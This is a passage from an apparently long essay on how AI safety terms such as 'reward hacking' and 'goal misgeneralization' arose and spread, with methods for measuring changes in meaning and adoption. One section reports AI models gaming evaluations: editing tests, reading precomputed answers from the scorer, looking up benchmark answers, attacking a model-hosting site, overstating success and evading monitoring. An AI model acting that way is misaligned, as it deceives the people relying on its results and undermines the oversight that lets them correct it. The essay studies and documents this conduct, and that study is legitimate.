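This turns 83 percent back into 90 and 41 percent back into 30. It works only if the error rates are the same in both years, so the hand-coded test papers should come from every period. Early papers are a particular concern because a language model was probably trained on far more recent text about cheating chatbots than old text about boats, and may assign the newer sense to a 2017 paper. Switching to a new version of the model partway through would also look like a change in meaning, so the same version should code the papers from every year.

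### Detecting a change from the surrounding words

Embeddings can show that a term's meaning may have changed before anyone has written a codebook. Older embeddings represent each word as a single list of numbers, based on all the words that appear near it. Contextual embeddings give each *occurrence* its own list based on the sentence it appears in, so "hacking" gets different numbers next to "proxy reward" than next to "unit tests". A researcher collects all the sentences containing the term, computes an embedding of the term in each one, and groups similar embeddings. If one group makes up 10 percent of occurrences in 2020 and 60 percent in 2026, the use of the term has changed, and the researcher can read sentences from each group to see how.

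However, a new group can reflect a new subject instead of a new sense. Papers on image generation and papers on chatbots would probably form separate groups even if both used the training sense. The two senses of "reward hacking" are also unusually hard to separate with embeddings, because a paper about a model that *learned* to edit tests and a paper about a finished model that edits tests contain almost the same words. They differ in whether anyone trained the model on the result. Embeddings are useful for choosing which papers to read, but a researcher still has to read them to identify the sense.

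### Papers ahead of the change

Soni, Lerman and Eisenstein (2020), in *Follow the Leader*, looked for documents that were early to use words in a new sense. They studied 2.4 million computer science abstracts and 3.9 million American legal opinions. In each collection they fitted one set of embeddings, of the older type, to the oldest 500,000 documents and another to the newest 500,000. They picked the 1,000 words whose nearest neighbours differed most between the two. "Laundering", for example, moved from clothes to money, and "android" from robots to phones.

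Next they scored every use of such a word *w* by its surrounding words *c*:

score = Σ log [*P*_new(*c* | *w*) / *P*_old(*c* | *w*)]

*P*_new is the probability of finding *c* near *w* according to the newer embeddings, and *P*_old is the same probability according to the older ones. A positive score means that the surrounding words fit the new meaning better. In an invented example, "tests" is four times as likely near "hacking" in the new period as in the old, and "proxy" is a third as likely. A passage containing both scores log 4 + log(1/3), or about 0.29, so it leans slightly towards the new meaning. A document's score is the highest that any of the 1,000 words reaches in it, relative to other documents from the same year.

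The quarter of abstracts with the most advanced usage had about twice as many expected citations as the bottom quarter, after controlling for age, length, number of authors and references, and content. For legal opinions, the ratio was 1.6.

Soni and colleagues warn against concluding that new meanings cause citations. Helpful terminology may attract readers, but a paper that people cite for its methods will also shape how they write. Their example is the 2003 paper on latent Dirichlet allocation, which gave a second meaning to "LDA", already the abbreviation for linear discriminant analysis. The paper is widely cited, but probably more because the method is powerful than because of the name. The same caution would apply to METR's post if it turned out to be an early use of "reward hacking" to mean cheating on tests.

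The method handles only single words, so it too would need the joined form "reward_hacking". It also needs enough uses in the old period to establish the old meaning, which is a problem for a term that was rare before 2020.

### Meanings that belong to a field

A word can also mean different things in different fields at the same time. *Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) measured this in 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields. For each of several thousand common words, the study used a language model to propose five substitutes for each of 1,000 occurrences, then treated substitutes that tended to appear together as one sense. "Bias" had one sense close to "skew" in statistics, one close to "charge" in optoelectronics and one close to "preference" in cognitive psychology.

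They then measured how strongly each sense belonged to a field, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no connection. They checked the scores against 11,548 pairs of a word and a subfield, where the online dictionary Wiktionary marks the word as specialised in that subfield. Scores based on senses recovered more of these pairs than scores based on words alone. Mathematics, technology, physics and economics stood out for using common words in special senses.

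In computer science, papers whose abstracts had more field-specific senses were cited more, while those with more field-specific words were cited less. Papers with more of either were cited by a narrower range of fields. Lucy and colleagues stress that these are associations, not effects. Their method also handles only single words, although a word's sense depends partly on the phrases it appears in. The method is worth trying on "hacking", to see whether the substitutes in safety papers resemble "exploitation" and those in papers about evaluations resemble "cheating".

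A term's meaning can appear to change when nobody has changed how they use it, because the mix of fields using the term has changed. In the invented example, the original sense fell from 90 to 30 percent. Suppose that people who train models wrote all 100 papers in the first year and 250 in the later year, and used the original sense 90 percent of the time in both. Suppose also that people who test finished models wrote another 750 papers in the later year and used the original sense 10 percent of the time. The original sense then appears in 225 + 75 = 300 of that year's 1,000 papers, which is the 30 percent in the table. Calculating the shares separately for each community would show that the trainers' share stayed at 90 percent and that the fall came entirely from the arrival of the testers.

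## Telling a new idea from a new name

Coding the senses of a term keeps a researcher from counting two ideas as one. The opposite mistake is to count an old idea as new because it has a new name. A new name can spread to hundreds of papers while researchers continue doing the same work as before.

Under the relabeling hypothesis, authors who use a new name would have written the same papers without it, using an older name or none. If so, their papers should differ from older ones only in wording, mostly in the title and introduction. If the idea is new, or if the name helped people see something they had missed, the papers should also differ in the work they report.

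| Where to look | Prediction if only the name changed | Prediction if the work changed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly counts | Older names fall as the new one rises | Older names may hold steady while the new one rises |
| Methods and benchmarks | Same as in papers with older names | Experiments that nobody had run before |
| References | Same works, plus the origin paper | Works that the older papers had no use for |
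| Distinctions | The new name covers the same cases | Authors separate cases they used to treat alike |
| Choice of problems | Same | Problems that earlier work passed over |

*Tortured phrases* (2021) documents an extreme case of new names without new content. It lists published papers that replace established terms with odd synonyms, such as "profound neural organization" for "deep neural network" and "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". A program that scores papers higher for introducing new phrases would rate these papers highly.

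### Adding the names together

The quickest test is synonym pooling, which means counting all the names for an idea instead of only the new one. In this invented example, no paper uses both an older name and the new one.

| Invented example | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers using an older name | 80 | 20 |
| Papers using the new name | 0 | 90 |
| Whole family | 80 | 110 |
| Family if it had grown with the field (1.4-fold) | | 112 |

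The family grew only from 80 papers to 110, although a graph of the new name alone would show a steep rise from 0 to 90. The field grew 1.4-fold, so the older names would have reached 112 papers if they had kept pace. They fell to 20 instead, which is 92 fewer, and the new name makes up 90 of those. Field growth and a change of name are therefore enough to explain the counts, without a new idea.

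They don't rule one out, though. Counts this small vary by chance from year to year. If they vary like counts of independent events, the gap between 110 and 112 has a standard error of about 16, so the data would also fit a real gain of 30 papers. And the total can stay level while the content changes, if the 90 authors now run experiments that the earlier 80 never thought of.

Growth in the family can also be misleading. Suppose the family had reached 150 papers, 38 more than expected. Some authors may already have been describing the problem without using any of its names, as OpenAI did in its post on the boat. If there were 30 such papers in the first year, the true starting count was 110, and growth at the field's rate would have brought it to 154. The apparent gain would come from authors naming something they already wrote about.

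The result also depends on which names go into the pool. For goal misgeneralization, a narrow pool would contain only "objective robustness failure" and other names for the same distinction. A wider one would add "shortcut learning" and "underspecification", two older terms for models that learn the wrong thing from their training data. The widest would include everything on distribution shift, a literature so large that adding or removing a few dozen papers would make no visible difference. It is best to report all three, because the narrow pool can make an old idea look new and the widest can hide a real change.

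An older name can itself cover work published under several earlier names. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) say that the phenomenon isn't new and offer "shortcut learning" as a common heading for work published under names such as "dataset bias", "learning under covariate shift" and "the Clever Hans effect". Anyone who pools "shortcut learning" with "goal misgeneralization" should therefore decide whether to include those earlier names too.

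One way to find names for the pool is to follow a well-known example. Geirhos and colleagues, for instance, described a pneumonia classifier as a case of shortcut learning, and six years later Rogero listed the same classifier under reward hacking. A search for either name would miss the other account.

Some recent research on agents still uses the term "shortcut learning", which should be disappearing there if "goal misgeneralization" were simply its new name. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) uses the older term for robots three years after the new one appeared. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) has a passage headed "Misgeneralization" that also mentions shortcut learning and calls the learning problem underspecified. Two papers can't establish a trend, but they show that authors still have a choice of names and that one paper can be counted under several.

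### Comparing the papers

Pooled counts need a check against the papers' content. A researcher could draw 50 papers that use the new name and 50 that use only older names, all from the same years, so that general progress in the field doesn't distinguish the two groups. An assistant would remove the titles, abstracts and introductions, and replace every name in the family with the same neutral word. Readers would then guess which group each paper came from.

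If authors changed only the name, the readers should do no better than chance. With 100 papers, guessing would give between 40 and 60 right answers about 95 percent of the time, so 58 would be weak evidence of a difference and 75 would be strong evidence. The readers should also write down which features of each paper they based their answer on, because a new kind of test environment is evidence of new work but a certain writing style isn't.

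Researchers can compare reference lists in a similar way, after removing the paper that introduced the term. Authors who only rename their work often cite that paper too, so the citation doesn't show whether the rest of their reading has changed.

When researchers switch from an old term to a new one, comparing their papers from before and after the switch is especially informative. If the same team used the same benchmark to answer the same question both times, that is strong evidence that the new term is a new name for the same idea.

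### The coin under older names

Three older concepts covered the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. The broadest is failure under distribution shift, in which a system does worse when conditions differ from its training. Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a "strict subset" of generalization failures, so they claim a new division within known failures rather than a new kind of event.

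Underspecification is more precise. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. These models may behave very differently in use, but the process has no way to choose among them. This fits CoinRun, because an agent that pursued the coin and an agent that just headed right would have earned the same reward in training.

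The test D'Amour and colleagues used fits less well. They trained models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets a program's random starting values, and then looked for differences between the models on specially designed inputs. But Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across seeds. The training levels were consistent with more than one goal, and training apparently produced the same one each time, so comparing seeds could have missed the problem entirely.

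Shortcut learning comes closest. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data similar to the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons using pictures where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. Like the CoinRun agent, the network learns the location instead of the object, so its performance falls to random guessing once the shapes can appear anywhere. The paper also has a section on agents, so Geirhos and colleagues didn't think of shortcuts as a problem only for classifiers.

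The table compares the CoinRun agent with the agent from Shah's experiments that got stuck when its view was upside down.

| Concept | What it requires | CoinRun agent | Stuck agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure under distribution shift | Worse results in new conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Shortcut learning | A rule that works only on data like the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Underspecification | Training can't choose between solutions that later differ | Yes | Possibly |
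| Goal misgeneralization | The system stays capable but pursues another goal | Yes | No |

Only the last concept clearly separates the two agents. That makes it worth having if the separation matters, and another of Shah's experiments suggests that it does. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected more and more negative reward. The agent's skill led to a worse result than doing nothing or moving at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

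Capability and goal are harder to separate in a classifier. If the network mistakes a star for a moon, it is unclear whether it has lost the ability to recognise stars or has competently sorted the picture by position. Langosco and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction, because capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and the goal to understanding the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) similarly associates goal misgeneralization with shortcut reward functions and the older concept of shortcut learning with shortcut policies, or ways of acting.

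Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with naming this division earlier, in 2018, when he called generalization failures "benign" if the agent merely fails and "malign" if it capably pursues something unintended. So "goal misgeneralization" adds something to "shortcut learning" but very little to "malign generalization failure". Anyone claiming that a term introduced a new idea has to specify which older term they are comparing it with.

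### Two versions of one paper

The paper that replaced "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization" kept its central experiments, so its versions can be compared unusually directly. The conference's web page preserves a stage between the 2021 version and the final one.

| | 2021 version | Conference page, 2022 | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the failure | Objective robustness failure | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
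| Broader category | Robustness failure | Robustness failure | Generalization failure |
| Contrast with lost capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal definition | Left to later work | Abstract doesn't mention one | Yes |

Koch and colleagues had already drawn the full contrast between capability and goal under the old name in 2021. They explained that a model misled by a spurious correlation may become incapable or may capably pursue the wrong objective, with very different consequences. They also distinguished the second case from reward hacking, in which the model scores high rather than low. The new name therefore only relabeled the central idea and the CoinRun result.

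The formal definition was a real addition. Langosco and colleagues calculate two probabilities for the path an agent takes through a test level. The first is the probability that an agent pursuing a reward would take that path, averaged over many possible rewards. The second is the probability that a policy with no goal would take it, averaged over many such policies. If the first is higher on average and the agent earns little of the intended reward, they call the failure goal misgeneralization. The final version of the paper also tests the definition in a small grid world.

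This addition probably came from a new collaborator with a suitable tool rather than from the new name. The 2021 version had already called a more rigorous definition "obviously desirable" but outside the project's scope. The definition in the final version builds on a 2018 framework by Laurent Orseau and others. Orseau is an author of the final version but is not among the five authors listed on the conference page. The final version also cites the work on shortcut learning and underspecification, which the 2021 reference list lacked, so the relation to those older ideas became clearer after the renaming.

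Shah and colleagues then changed the definition to require that the system *could* achieve the intended goal in the test setting, for instance after a little extra training. An agent that skilfully pursues a wrong goal but couldn't have achieved the right one meets Langosco's definition but not theirs. One of their examples comes from outside reinforcement learning, and someone working only with the 2021 version's game-playing agents would not have tested it. They gave a language model ten sample dialogues about arithmetic, each with exactly two unknown values to ask about. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model still asked "What's 6?" before answering.

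### Names that promise too much

A name can also spread further than the idea behind it because the name itself is attractive. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes three ways this happens.

A *suggestive definition* gives a technical meaning to a word that already has an everyday one, such as "curiosity" or "reading comprehension". Readers then assume that the everyday meaning applies, without any argument that it does. "Goal" can be criticized for this, since it suggests that the agent wants something. Shah and colleagues try to prevent that inference by stating that a system need not represent a goal internally or want to pursue it. "Reward hacking" has a similar problem, because people usually think of hacking as deliberate.

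*Overloading* means using an established technical term loosely. "Covariate shift" refers to a change in a model's inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels unchanged. An influential paper on batch normalization, a training technique, used the term for any change in the inputs. By 2018, according to Lipton and Steinhardt, that paper was the top Google Scholar result for "covariate shift". Someone who picks the origin paper by its prominence could easily credit the paper that misused the term.

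"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" uses Marvin Minsky's term *suitcase word* for a word that packs several meanings together. One of its examples is "generalization", which can mean doing well on new data of the same kind or coping with a different population or the real world. "Misgeneralization" has the same ambiguity. The paper accepts that suitcase words are useful in ordinary speech and as names for broad ambitions, and objects mainly to their use in technical arguments.

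These complaints come from within the field. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the 2016 agenda that made "reward hacking" prominent, and he and Lipton both give examples of the faults from their own papers. Their evidence is a set of selected cases, so it shows that the practices exist and do harm, but not how common they are.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term for presenting a general improvement in AI as progress on safety. To detect it, they combined each language model's scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then used rank correlations to check whether benchmarks with safety-related names put the models in the same order.

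Scores on several safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capabilities. The correlation was 88.8 percent for QuALITY, a reading test used in work on scalable oversight, 81.2 percent for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, which rates how well chatbots answer questions. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Bias benchmarks mostly had low correlations with capabilities, and a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had a correlation of −66.8 percent, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse on it. A safety-related name was therefore a poor guide to whether a benchmark tracked general capabilities.

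Ren and colleagues list the difference between misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization among "dubious intuitive arguments" for working on alignment. They conclude that many distinctions between capability and alignment with human preferences are "distinctions without a difference". That is a fair reading of their chatbot results, but they didn't test agents for goal misgeneralization. A high correlation also can't prove that two benchmarks measure the same thing, since two separate abilities can both improve as models grow. Testing the distinction would require putting many agents in unfamiliar levels and scoring separately how well they get around and how often they pursue the intended goal. The CoinRun agent would score high on the first and low on the second.

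A broad label can also cover older work that has not itself changed. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers that they counted as AI safety. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, a concern that long predates recent interest in AI safety. They also observe that the term "mechanistic interpretability" became prominent only recently, although researchers had studied the inner workings of deep networks for years, often under the name "explainable AI".

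They interpret AI safety as continuing a long tradition of engineering for safety and reliability, which they regard as a strength. But the breadth comes partly from their method. They searched for papers on AI that contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" was bound to bring in a lot of work on noisy data. They did exclude papers with no clear safety motivation, which makes the label less arbitrary. Since they ended the search in November 2023 and left out most preprints and all forum posts, the review probably underrepresents newer vocabulary. Tracing adoption therefore requires checking who applied a label, because a label that a reviewer added afterwards doesn't show that the paper's authors adopted the term.

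### Work that followed the distinction

Later research answers Ren's doubt better than the original definitions do. If the distinction between capability and goal adds nothing, we would expect researchers who take it seriously to run the same experiments as everyone else.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used it to prove their first theorem, which shows that training can produce behavior that scores close to the best possible but does much worse later. Their example is a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in one corner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of the training levels and that scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90 percent of the levels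 the mouse meets later, and ignoring it lowers the mouse's score by more than 0.5 each time, the average loss is more than 0.45.

The second theorem concerns training that minimises the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. An adversary keeps choosing levels where that gap is large, so a mouse that ignores the cheese meets more and more levels where ignoring it fails. In the ideal case, this method rules out goal misgeneralization on any mix of the available levels. In the experiments, existing methods of this type did better than standard training but didn't always prevent misgeneralization.

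These training methods date from 2020 to 2022, and researchers had promoted them for faster learning and more robust skills. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reused them, as the relabeling hypothesis would predict, but to study a question about goals that the earlier researchers had not asked. Their theorems are also new. The paper is weaker evidence of adoption, because David Krueger is an author of both it and the Langosco paper. If the Langosco paper counts as the origin paper, the same circle of people is developing its own idea.

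In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether agents have consistent preferences in situations they were never trained for. They trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, and trained some to find a second object afterwards. They then placed each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects in a maze and recorded which object the agent reached first.

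To test whether the agents' choices were consistent, they gave each object a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often an agent will choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores on some pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, although nothing in the training had required consistent choices. Agents also kept some of their preference for the first object's features after training on the second. A researcher who recorded only a drop in performance would have no reason to ask whether the agents' choices formed a consistent order.

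Other papers use the vocabulary even though the idea behind it didn't shape their research. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how its results relate to the distinction that Langosco and colleagues proposed, but states that the work "was not established on this perspective". A search would still find the term, a correct account of it and a citation.

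### What a shared name is good for

Even pure relabeling can be useful if it brings together work that people could not easily find before. Geirhos and colleagues connected failures in image recognition and language processing with what psychologists call "unintended cue learning" in animals. In one of their examples, rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Someone searching for "dataset bias" would have been unlikely to find that study. Krakovna's list did something similar for specification gaming.

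A shared name also makes results easier to compare. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young found that shape generally mattered more than colour. The objects and training differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but someone trying to predict which goal an agent will learn needs to explain both. Fewer readers would notice the difference if one study were labelled "objective robustness" and the other "feature preference".

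The third use is teaching. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains goal misgeneralization with the coin example, which shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The name and its standard example let the paper make that point in a few sentences. But the paper also treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization, which stretches the term to cover a problem from another term family.

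These cases are evidence that people use shared names for searching, comparing and teaching, but they don't measure how much the names help. A small experiment could measure this for searching. One group of researchers would get the term "goal misgeneralization" and another only a description of the CoinRun failure, and both would have an hour to find as many similar cases as they could. If the first group found more cases, especially from outside its own specialty, the name would have proved useful even if it refers to nothing new.

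## Testing whether the source caused the adoption

A useful name can owe its spread to something other than the document that introduced it. Suppose Ana uses "reward hacking" in a paper in 2024, and her co-author Ben uses it in a paper of his own in 2025. Ben may have learned the term from Ana, but there are rival explanations:

- **Common cause.** Both saw models cheat and needed a word for it.
- **Similar authors.** They work together because both train models on rewards, and people who do that often end up using the term.
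- **Independent invention.** Ben put two everyday words together without having seen them together before.
- **Pressure.** A reviewer asked Ben to use the term, or a funder's call for proposals contained it.

Researchers are likely to come up with the idea of reward hacking independently, but less likely to come up with the same name, because someone naming the problem from scratch could just as well write "reward gaming" or "reward hijacking". If hundreds of authors use one phrase when several would do, most of them must have got it from somebody, but the shared phrase alone doesn't identify the source.

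An author may adopt a term under pressure from a reviewer or funder. If a reviewer asked for the term, the first preprint should lack it and the published version should have it. Some conferences, including ICLR, publish their reviews, so the request may be on record. If the term appeared in a funder's call for proposals, one can check whether the same authors used it before the call came out. Pressure does pass a term from one person to another, but an author who adds a term to satisfy a reviewer may change one sentence and leave the rest of the paper as it was.

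A common cause and similarity between authors are harder to rule out, because either can produce the same papers in the same order as influence would.

### Why colleagues use the same words

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) uses the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. They might also both jump because they love thrills, which is why they became friends, or because the bridge is collapsing. Holding Joey back would help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him. Similarly, removing the term from Ana's paper would change Ben's wording only if he got it from her, directly or through others.

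As a causal diagram, their argument has these arrows when applied to Ana and Ben:

- Ana's interests → whether she uses the term in 2024
- Ben's interests → whether he uses the term in 2025
- both people's interests → whether they work together
- Ana's use in 2024 → Ben's use in 2025, if they work together

A researcher wants to measure how much Ana's use of a term influenced Ben's, but can see only who wrote what and with whom. Because interests affect who works together, Ana and Ben, who are co-authors, probably have similar interests. Ana's use of the term is evidence of her interests, and so of Ben's, which means her wording would predict his even if he had never read her work.

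Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Shalizi and Thomas show that when the relevant interests are unobserved, observational data cannot in general separate homophily from influence without strong further assumptions. Both authors may also be responding to the same outside event. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding and treats it as a separate problem, because people with ties share surroundings as well as traits.

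A hypothetical example shows how large the illusion of influence can be. Suppose that, of 1,000 authors, 200 train models on rewards and 800 do other work. Each year, 30 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second use the term, and no author influences another. Each author has one co-author, who belongs to the same group.

| Invented example | Authors | Use the term in year two | Share |
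|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author used it in year one | 100 (60 trainers, 40 others) | 18 + 2 = 20 | 20% |
| Co-author did not | 900 (140 trainers, 760 others) | 42 + 38 = 80 | 8.9% |

Having a co-author who used the term appears to more than double an author's chance of using it. The difference disappears if trainers and non-trainers are analyzed separately, but that requires knowing which authors are trainers.

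A one-way citation from Ben to Ana wouldn't settle whether her work led him to adopt a term. If Ben follows Ana's work and she doesn't follow his, influence should run only from her to him. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning by simulating 400 people who each named one friend and had no influence on one another. In about 77 percent of 5,000 runs, the estimated effects in the two directions still differed in the same way, where chance alone would give 50 percent.

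Copying can also make people's choices seem to result from their own traits. In another of their simulations, each person had a fixed trait and repeatedly copied the choice of a random neighbour. The trait had no effect on anyone's choice, but neighbours tended to share it, so after some time one choice became associated with one trait. Later in the same run, the association reversed. Similarly, if one laboratory mostly writes "specification gaming" and another "reward hacking", the difference may come from copying among colleagues rather than from differences in their research.

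Shalizi and Thomas propose a test that ignores ties. They would split everyone at random into two halves, check whether the earlier behaviour of one half predicts the later behaviour of the other, and repeat this with many splits. Under their assumptions, only influence can make one half predictive of the other. But their diagram omits outside events. If models start cheating and authors take up the term over the next two years, each half's behaviour will predict the other's even without any influence between them.

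A researcher's existing interests could explain the adoption without the source, and the most direct remedy is to measure those interests. Earlier papers make this easier because they show what the researcher worked on, but some relevant facts stay hidden. For example, a researcher may have started to worry about rewards after a training run went wrong, and never written about it.

### Models that cheat in public

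The common cause for "reward hacking" is that, from 2025, models people used every day visibly cheated on coding tasks and tests. Such cheating is what the term means in its task sense.

In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the report published with the model, Anthropic described how the model tailored code to its tests and sometimes changed the tests to fit its code. Anthropic didn't find this behaviour in user testing because it was rare in normal use, but found it through automated monitoring of the training runs. The card discusses the behaviour under the heading "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests" and puts "reward hacking" in quotation marks.

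In May 2025, the system card for the Claude 4 models had a section called "Reward hacking". On coding problems that Anthropic picked because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prone to hack them, its classifier found hacks in 44 percent of that model's answers, 9 percent of Claude Opus 4's and 4 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's. On coding tasks with no honest solution, the rates were 78 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51 percent for both newer models. By autumn, the abstract of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) listed reward hacking among the behaviours evaluated.

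Within months, Anthropic went from putting the phrase in quotation marks to using it as a section heading. Its models' behaviour is an obvious reason for the change. Strictly speaking, this isn't adoption, because two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, are the first two authors listed on the 2016 agenda.

METR published its findings on 5 June 2025. In one test, it asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. The model's program instead searched the scoring system's memory for the answer, which the system had already computed, and switched off part of the timing. On one task, o3 cheated in every run. METR asked it ten times whether the plan for the fast program matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. On another task, with 20 runs per instruction, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs, both with the original instructions and with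 the added line "Please do not cheat."

The cases became more elaborate in 2026. Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, from September 2026, includes these:

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February to March | METR found Claude Opus 4.6 trying to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks |
| March | Anthropic reported that the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online |
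| June | The coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max; it judged that 63 percent of the successful ones had looked up a known solution |
| July | OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests |

Cheating also occurred outside tests. The research group Transluce examined records of people working with coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success or evaded monitoring in nearly 2 percent of the records.

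Anyone writing about coding agents in 2026 needed a term for the behavior that "reward hacking" describes, regardless of who coined it. A steep rise in the term's use since 2025 is therefore weak evidence that a 2016 agenda was influential.

However, the cheating doesn't explain why people chose the term "reward hacking". METR could have written "cheating" throughout, but followed common usage, which must have come from earlier users. It makes sense to separate growth in the whole family of related terms since 2025, which probably reflects mostly the common cause, from the share of "reward hacking" within that family, which may reflect whoever made that name familiar.

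Papers from 2017 to 2024 are also a better place to look for the agenda's influence than papers from 2025 and 2026, because fewer people had seen a commercial model cheat before 2025. But researchers already knew about the boat and similar cases, so the earlier period has common causes too.

If the agenda was one reason Anthropic looked for cheating and published what it found, then part of the common cause is an effect of the agenda. A study that subtracted everything due to the publicised cases would also subtract that effect. I know of no statistical correction for this. The best evidence would probably come from asking the people who set up the monitoring.

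### Comparing authors before and after

A standard way to estimate a source's causal effect is to compare people who came across it with people who didn't, before and after the exposure. The change in the unexposed group is used to estimate how the exposed group would have changed without the source. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

In an invented example, the exposed authors are those who attended a talk about a new term.

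| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed authors using the term | 2% | 8% | +6 points |
| Other authors using the term | 1% | 5% | +4 points |
| Difference | | | +2 points |

Including the comparison group reduces the talk's estimated effect from 6 points to 2. The two groups can start from different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same number of points without the talk. This is more plausible if they moved in parallel for several years beforehand, though they might not have continued to do so.

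The assumption matters a lot when a term starts out rare. Use grew fourfold among the exposed authors and fivefold among the others. If use among the exposed authors would also have grown fivefold without the talk, it would have reached 10 percent, and the estimated effect is minus 2 points. The same four numbers can support either conclusion, so a researcher should decide beforehand which kind of growth to expect, and check which kind fits earlier years.

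Choosing the comparison group is also difficult, because people usually choose what they read. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) works around this with records of 551,000 invitations to review papers for a medical journal between 2012 and 2022. People who accepted an invitation had already been citing the paper's corresponding author more than others did, so they were unsuitable for a fair comparison. The team instead compared two groups who did not review. About 247,000 invitees clicked to decline, so they had probably seen the title and abstract. Another 204,000 never responded and probably hadn't seen them.

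Before the invitation, the two groups cited the corresponding author at nearly identical rates. Afterwards, those who had clicked cited that author 14 percent more, or 12 percent more after adjusting for factors such as past collaboration and seniority. A glance at an email was enough to produce this increase, though it is tiny in absolute terms, about 0.002 extra citations per person per year.

This shows that review can spread knowledge by letting people see a paper, without any pressure. The outcome was citations, so it doesn't show that they picked up the paper's vocabulary. People who click to decline may also differ from people who ignore their email in ways that only start to matter later, for instance if they are about to publish more.

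For "reward hacking", the equivalent risk is that the common cause affects exposed authors more strongly. People who attend a talk on faulty rewards in 2025 are more likely than others to spend the next year working with models that cheat. Their use of the term would then rise faster even if the talk had no influence on them.

### Fixed effects for ideas and adopters

Researchers can remove some of these differences by following many terms at once. Cheng and Weinberg (2021), in *Marginalized and Overlooked?*, did so for biomedicine. They took every word, word pair and word triplet that first appeared in MEDLINE titles and abstracts between 1980 and 2008, and kept the 0.01 percent from each year that later papers mentioned most. Limiting the sample to ideas from scientists in the United States left 3,427 ideas, including "polymerase chain reaction".

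For each idea, Cheng and Weinberg counted as potential adopters the researchers who had already published on at least one of its originators' topics. They measured each one's distance from the nearest originator in the co-author network. A direct co-author is at distance 1, a co-author's co-author at distance 2, and so on. They built the network from papers published in the idea's first year and the two years before it, so that the idea's later success could not affect the distances. Adoption meant using the term within the next five years in a paper that no originator co-authored.

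Their model has roughly this form:

adoption = effect of distance + constant for the idea + constant for the adopter + error

The constants are called fixed effects. The idea's constant absorbs whatever makes that idea more or less popular with everybody, including any common cause that affects all potential adopters equally, and the adopter's constant absorbs that person's general readiness to take up new terms. This leaves the question of whether the same person is more likely to adopt ideas that started nearby than ideas that started far away.

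In a sample of 7.6 million pairs of an idea and a potential adopter, only 0.1 percent ended in adoption. Distance mattered enormously by comparison:

| Distance from the nearest originator | Extra chance of adoption, compared with distances above 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 points |
| 2 | 0.88 points |
| 3 | 0.24 points |
| 4 | 0.06 points |
| 5 | 0.01 points |

The figure for direct co-authors was 2.47 points without the fixed effects, and adding them barely changed it. So the pattern doesn't come from popular ideas starting in well-connected places or from well-connected people adopting everything.

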